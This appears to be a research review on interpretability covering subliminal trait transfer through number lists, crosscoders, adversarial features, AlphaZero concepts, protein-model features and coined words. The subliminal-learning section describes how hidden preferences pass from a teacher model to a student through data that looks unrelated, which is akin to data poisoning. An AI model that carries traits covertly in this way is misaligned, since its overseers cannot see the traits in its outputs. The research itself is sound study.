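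For example, suppose the teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), Δ is (1, 1), and a model's preference for cats is the sum of its two weights. On the input (1, 0), the teacher now outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. The student can match the teacher by moving to (1, 0), which raises its preference for cats from 0 to 1. A student that starts at (3, 0) outputs 3 and has to move down to (1, 0), so the same training lowers its preference from 3 to 1. Real networks aren't linear, so the argument holds for them only under certain conditions, such as sufficiently small steps.

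#### Is a shared start necessary?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some, but it was much weaker. They fine-tuned small Pythia language models on numbers from teachers that favoured particular animals, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from teachers without a preference. The table shows how many students gave the favoured animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical increase among those students. Few students would beat every control by chance.

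| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In this family of models, sharing starting weights clearly mattered more than sharing training texts. That wasn't true of another family, OLMo, where the median rise was 2.1 points for models that shared only their starting weights, 3.4 for those that shared only their training texts and 2.5 for those that shared neither. The original theory explains why transfer is strongest between copies of the same model, but it doesn't cover these weaker cases.

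Part of the signal lies in simple number frequencies. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher's lists began with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. This fits a proposal described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain unrelated tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the order of the numbers seems essential in other models, because shuffling them destroyed the effect.

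Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a direction that has the same effect as the teacher's instructions. When the researchers couldn't make a model prefer an animal by steering, as with raccoons and frogs, the preference also failed to transfer. Tang and colleagues found the same correlation, but could no longer detect it once they accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal. They also obtained transfer when they updated all the weights with plain gradient descent. This counts against the claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices.

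Skills can transfer this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher fine-tuned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters. A control student, trained on answers from the teacher's original version, stayed at 26.6 per cent.

Subliminal learning is a serious problem for inferring shared concepts from transfer. How often a number appears in a list can carry information about elephants from one network to another, even though a person reading the list would learn nothing about elephants. The transfer works only because of how those networks happen to be built and trained.

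### What does further training add or remove?

Crosscoders let researchers compare features before and after fine-tuning. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for two or more models. For two models that process the same token and produce the vectors h₁ and h₂, it computes

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b)

ĥ₁ = D₁z + b₁ and ĥ₂ = D₂z + b₂

Each feature has a single strength in z but a separate direction in each model, given by column d₁ of D₁ for the first model and column d₂ of D₂ for the second. The feature's relative norm is |d₂| / (|d₁| + |d₂|). A value near 0 means that only the first model has the feature, a value near 0.5 means that both do, and a value near 1 means that only the second does.

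*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen language models on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated complete solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. Both methods improved the models' mathematics, but their effects on other skills differed greatly. On a test of common sense, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.6 per cent before training, 76.1 after reinforcement learning and 30.1 after supervised fine-tuning.

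Most features had relative norms near 0.5 after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features with values above 0.8 and some near 0, which suggests that it added some features and removed others. Reinforcement learning produced few features in either range.

#### Why shared features can look new

These counts are uncertain because of a known artefact. Shi and colleagues trained their crosscoders with a sparsity penalty that multiplies each feature's strength by |d₁| + |d₂|, the lengths of its directions in the two models. A shared feature with strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Replacing it with two features, one for each model, gives the same total penalty, 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. The penalty therefore doesn't prevent the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature into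 one that looks lost and one that looks new.

The penalty can also hide a weak feature. Suppose a feature of strength 1 has a length of only 0.1 in the first model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.3. Keeping the feature there adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the loss through the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.1² = 0.01 through the reconstruction error. The crosscoder therefore drops it from the first model, and a feature that training only strengthened appears to be new. Both methods in the comparison used the same penalty, so the difference between them is more reliable than the number of new features for either.

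A top-k rule avoids the first problem, because two separate features use up two places instead of one. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this rule to study training in which a student model writes solutions and a teacher scores every token. It found no new features in the student. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were largely specific to them, and the student acquired none of these. For more than 98 per cent of the student's frequently used features, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20 per cent. Some changes were easy to interpret. With one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait" was active 35 per cent less often after training, almost exactly matching the teacher.

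A short round of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions added no features either. Yu and colleagues contrast this with the work of Shi and colleagues, who used solutions from a separate, stronger model. The different sparsity rules could also explain part of the disagreement.

The top-k rule has the opposite weakness. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that common shared features tend to take all the available places, so the crosscoder can miss a rare feature that fine-tuning added. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for predicting the difference between the two models. In a model that had learned a preference subliminally, they found one feature active on text about cats, games and scores, and another active on numbers.

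Crosscoders can also track how features change during pretraining. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared a Pythia model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and measured how much each feature contributed to correct grammar at each stage. Features for word endings such as "-ists" mattered most at the first two stages. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people became important at the second stage, and one for prepositions only at the last. Their crosscoders used a similar penalty, so some of these differences may be exaggerated.

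#### Which features carry over to other tasks?

Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the broad benefits of reinforcement learning. On five tests outside mathematics, they took the questions that the model answered incorrectly before training but correctly afterwards, and found the features that had strengthened most. The five tests shared 50 such features in one model and 16 in the other. Setting these features to zero in the trained models made 14 to 46 per cent of the correct answers wrong. Strengthening them in the original models corrected 12 to 56 per cent of the wrong answers.

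These figures overstate the effect, because the trained models had answered all of these questions correctly and the original models had answered all of them wrongly. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the first score and raise the second. A fairer test would compare the effect with that of changing the same number of random features. Yu and colleagues ran such a control. When they imposed the changes from the supervised round on a student that had skipped that round, its accuracy came close to that of a student that had completed it. Making the same changes to shuffled features did not have this effect.

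### Does transfer show that features are meaningful?

Transfer is good evidence that a representation is general, as long as untrained weights or shuffled data don't help just as much. It is weak evidence that people can name what the representation contains, because a feature doesn't need a name to be useful for a second task. Being general and being easy to name can even conflict within one network. In Yosinski and colleagues' networks, each output of the last layer stands for a familiar category, such as "tiger cat", but that layer is the one most specific to its original task. Across vision models, readability also had no clear relationship with performance.

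## Can a feature be real and useful but have no human name?

A feature can be real and useful without having a human name, at least in image recognition. Networks can classify ordinary photographs using patterns too faint for people to see, and different networks seem to learn some of the same patterns. It is harder to show that a network has a concept that people lack but could learn. The best evidence for this is a chess study with only four participants. In biology, researchers find many features that match no label in the databases they check, but those databases are incomplete.

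### Patterns too faint to see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. An altered photograph of a dog can look unchanged to a person while the network labels it "cat". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alteration often adds real evidence for "cat" that people can't see. Researchers had tended to treat such errors as malfunctions.

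"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging small alteration to the image. Suppose that two numbers describe each image in a made-up dataset. The first, for visible shape, is 10 for dogs and −10 for cats in nine images out of ten, and has the wrong sign in the rest. The second, for a faint texture, is 0.1 for every dog and −0.1 for every cat. The texture predicts the label better than the shape does, so training for accuracy favours it. But changing the texture number by 0.2, which nobody would notice in the image, can reverse its sign.

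To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until a trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on the result, then test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

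If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should do no better than guessing. The table gives the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

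The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network can learn to call dog shapes "cat" and will then get ordinary dogs wrong. Visible features therefore lower the score, so the correct answers must come from the invisible ones. With random targets, by contrast, traces of visible features can help a little, as Gabriel Goh showed in a reply.

Another reply, by Preetum Nakkiran, showed that some adversarial examples are malfunctions. Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled one network but not others, and that were useless for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. The mislabelled training set can therefore be used as a test. If a new network trained on it learns to classify ordinary photographs, the alterations contain information about photographs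 in general.

Different networks also seem to pick up the same invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

A pattern can predict labels in new photographs and still be an artefact. A lens flare, for example, comes from the camera but reliably indicates a bright light. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning and asks whether people would use these patterns to classify things if they could see them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This is a stricter standard than predicting labels,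 because a faint texture could be a real regularity in photographs and still be of little use except for labelling them.

These patterns matter for interpretation because networks use them, even if they are artefacts. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful and meaningful to people. Removing the patterns from the training data made networks harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

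### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can't learn to see a texture below the limits of their eyesight, but they might learn an unfamiliar chess idea. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without training on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas missing from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

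AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with ones it rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's vectors that used as few dimensions as possible and along which the chosen continuation scored higher at every step. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because ideas learned late in training are more likely to be new to people.

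They then filtered the directions in two ways. The first filter tested whether an idea could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrate the idea. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

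The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and separately from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave a closer match however many main directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 out of every 1,000 original candidates. An idea that strong players know but rarely use could also pass this filter, so it is only an approximate test of what people don't know.

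Each grandmaster tried four puzzles on each of three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

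The overall share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but calculating it across the 13 ideas gives at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than reported, although chance alone would rarely produce one this large.

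It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply look harder for strange moves. The study controlled for general improvement in the student network but not in the grandmasters. If some of them had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before the final test, the comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from the specific ideas.

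Two puzzles that illustrate one of AlphaZero's ideas show why a name is hard to find. In the first, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In the second, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Strong players know all of these elements, but Schut and colleagues could describe only loosely what the two plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

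### Unlabelled features in biology

Protein language models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split the models' vectors into features, then compare where each feature is active against databases of known protein parts and functions. The share of features that match depends heavily on the model, the database and the rule for counting a match.

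*RumiFold* (November 2026), a paper on a language model that predicts how proteins fold and what they do, checked features against more than 9,000 known concepts. In one version, 13.7 per cent of features matched a concept, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary. Most of the matching features detected a particular family of proteins or a large unit within a protein. The match also depended on training. Of 69 concepts for active sites, where a protein carries out its chemical reaction, 7 had their own feature in the protein model that supplied the input, 13 in the folding model before it learned to predict function, and 19 afterwards.

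The match was better in Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found labels for 45 to 59 per cent of their features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used the language model GPT-5 to write a biological description for every feature in a dictionary of 16,384. This complete coverage is weak evidence that every feature has a correct name, because a language model can describe almost anything.

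An unlabelled feature may track something that biologists haven't catalogued yet. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of motifs, which are short sequence patterns with a shared function, had only about 350 entries in 2025 because finding them by experiment takes so long. *InterPLM* (2024) reports coherent features in a protein model that matched no existing annotation, as well as features that could fill gaps in databases. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) looks for features that track local shapes. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* checks whether the parts of different proteins that activate a feature have similar structures, which can show that the feature is coherent before anyone has named it.

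In the single-cell models, 95 to 98.5 per cent of the unlabelled features were active together with labelled ones. According to the study, this is evidence that most of them aren't random noise, but it doesn't show they are biologically meaningful. We would expect the same result if the unlabelled features were fragments or mixtures of the labelled ones.

Laboratory experiments can provide stronger evidence. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for features that indicate whether nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Some features picked out known stabilisers, such as disulphide bonds. Others picked out amino acids that nobody had linked to stability, which the study calls candidates. Replacing those amino acids and measuring the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds would show whether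 they affect stability. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, 2025) similarly treats predictive features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

Even a feature with a name may need more testing. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a feature associated with prophages, which are virus genomes inserted into the DNA of bacteria. *LAMBDA* tested this feature on other genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others, so "prophage" is a useful but inexact label for it. It averaged 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's vectors.

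### Why might a feature have no name?

Apart from gaps in a catalogue, there are at least three explanations, and different tests can separate them.

The feature may be an artefact. If it comes from one network's weights, it should disappear when the network is retrained. If it comes from the extraction method, it should appear just as often in an untrained network. Subliminal learning works best between copies of the same model, which shows how closely a useful signal can depend on particular weights. Artefacts in the data are harder to detect because every network trained on the same data can learn them. Finding them requires data from a different source, such as another camera or laboratory.

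An unnamed feature may be a mixture of named ones. In the earlier example of four rotated word vectors, no ordinary word describes the first number, but it equals royalty plus gender, divided by 1.41. To test for a mixture, researchers can try to predict the feature's value on new inputs from a few named features, then check whether the network works equally well when the prediction replaces the actual value. The number of named features has to be small, because a large enough set can imitate almost anything. Schut and colleagues linked AlphaZero's ideas to known ones, such as control of space, but that doesn't show that the known ideas fully account for AlphaZero's.

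The third possibility is that people lack the concept. Researchers can test this by teaching one group the concept through examples, while a control group studies unrelated examples, and then asking both to recognise or apply it in new cases. If the first group does better, and no short combination of familiar concepts explains the result, its members have probably learned something new. Failure is harder to interpret, because the teaching may have been poor or the pattern may be beyond human perception. We could name a texture that nobody can see and build a device to detect it, but the name wouldn't help anyone predict which photographs contain it.

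### Coining words for what models have learned

Hewitt and colleagues, who propose coining new words for such concepts, also argue that a new word guards against wishful thinking. Researchers who label a neuron "sentiment" tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. With an unfamiliar word, they are more likely to remember that the neuron may track something different.

The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contain it. The other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Two of the three experiments trained words for behaviour that people wanted from the model. One word made Google's Gemma model much more likely to write answers of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. Without the new word, Gemma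 nearly always picked 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen number. The new word raised that chance substantially.

Only the third experiment tried to convey a distinction from the model to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. They then asked Gemma for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" what the word described. The first kind averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale, and the second averaged 3.2. One example of the first kind was effusive, and one of the second was a refusal. The difference is small, and people can describe it with words they already have.

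In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven properties, such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers. On average, putting the word in the prompt moved Gemma's answers 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, had another model summarise its replies, and put the summary in the prompt instead of the word. The summaries moved Gemma's answers 83 per cent of the way on average. But Gemma described some of the behaviour it had learned less well. For a word that made it use "like" more often, the description achieved only 32 per cent, compared with 103 per cent for the word itself.

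Some of the explanations worked on models but made no sense to people. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. People already have a word for brevity, but they don't connect brevity with "lack".

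The researchers' closest example of a concept without a human name was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Using the word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. Part of the concept may be brevity, because a word trained alongside it to produce short answers gave more probable ones 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers combined the word for probable answers with one for answers containing numbers, few answers were short, and 24 per cent were more probable than the reference, compared with 10 per cent for the numbers word alone. The concept may therefore include something besides brevity, but the combination also produced fewer answers with numbers than the numbers word alone, which could explain some of the increase.

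These experiments show that a new word can control a property, which is easier than helping people understand the property. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses new words only for control. It trains a word to stand for a worrying trait, uses that word as the whole system prompt during further training, and removes it before people use the model.

### Searching for unknowns

Sparse autoencoders seem better suited to finding unexpected concepts than to detecting or steering with known ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this difference explains the method's mixed record, and that researchers should use it mainly for discovery.

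For example, researchers may want to know what makes people click on a headline. They split the headlines' embeddings into features, pick the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Peng and colleagues report that this gave more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and that human raters found them more helpful. An imperfect feature does less harm here than in detection or steering, because once researchers have a concept such as "surprise", people can label the headlines for it directly and test the idea without the feature.

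But "unknown" here means only that the researcher couldn't have named the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues say it may be familiar once found. The procedure is poorly suited to finding concepts without names, because its output is a description in ordinary words. A predictive feature with no good description will either drop out or get a misleading one. To find nameless concepts, researchers could look among the features that predict clicks well but whose descriptions predict them poorly.

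### Will better models think in human concepts?

Hewitt and colleagues reject the view, held by some researchers, that the problem will shrink as models improve. The argument for that view is that language models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to competent code and poetry, so they seem to share more concepts with people than they used to. If the trend continues, the remaining differences should disappear.

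The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so any system that predicts well with limited resources will tend to find them. For instance, to predict how a cup of tea will cool, you need its temperature and volume but not the position of every molecule. If concepts like temperature, tree and king are summaries of this kind, capable networks should learn them for the same reasons people did.

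AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence for this view too. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and its training didn't reward playing like a person. A method that used no labels also found several factors that people could interpret. Imitation can't explain this overlap with human concepts, though a probe's success doesn't show that AlphaZero uses them.

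Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that systems with superhuman abilities will widen the gap. A more basic objection comes from the image experiments. The faint textures are useful and several network designs seem to learn them, so networks can converge on features that people don't share. Defenders of the hypothesis would have to explain why such patterns don't count as natural, or accept that people can't perceive some natural abstractions.

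Both sides could be right about the trend. Suppose a weak model has 100 concepts and people share 80 of them, while a stronger model has 1,000 and people share 900. The shared proportion has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, but the number of unfamiliar concepts has grown from 20 to 100. To measure the trend, researchers would need comparable samples of features from weaker and stronger models, and tests of how many of those features people can learn to recognise. The grandmaster study can't establish the trend, because Schut and colleagues deliberately searched for ideas that AlphaZero learned late and that human games lack.
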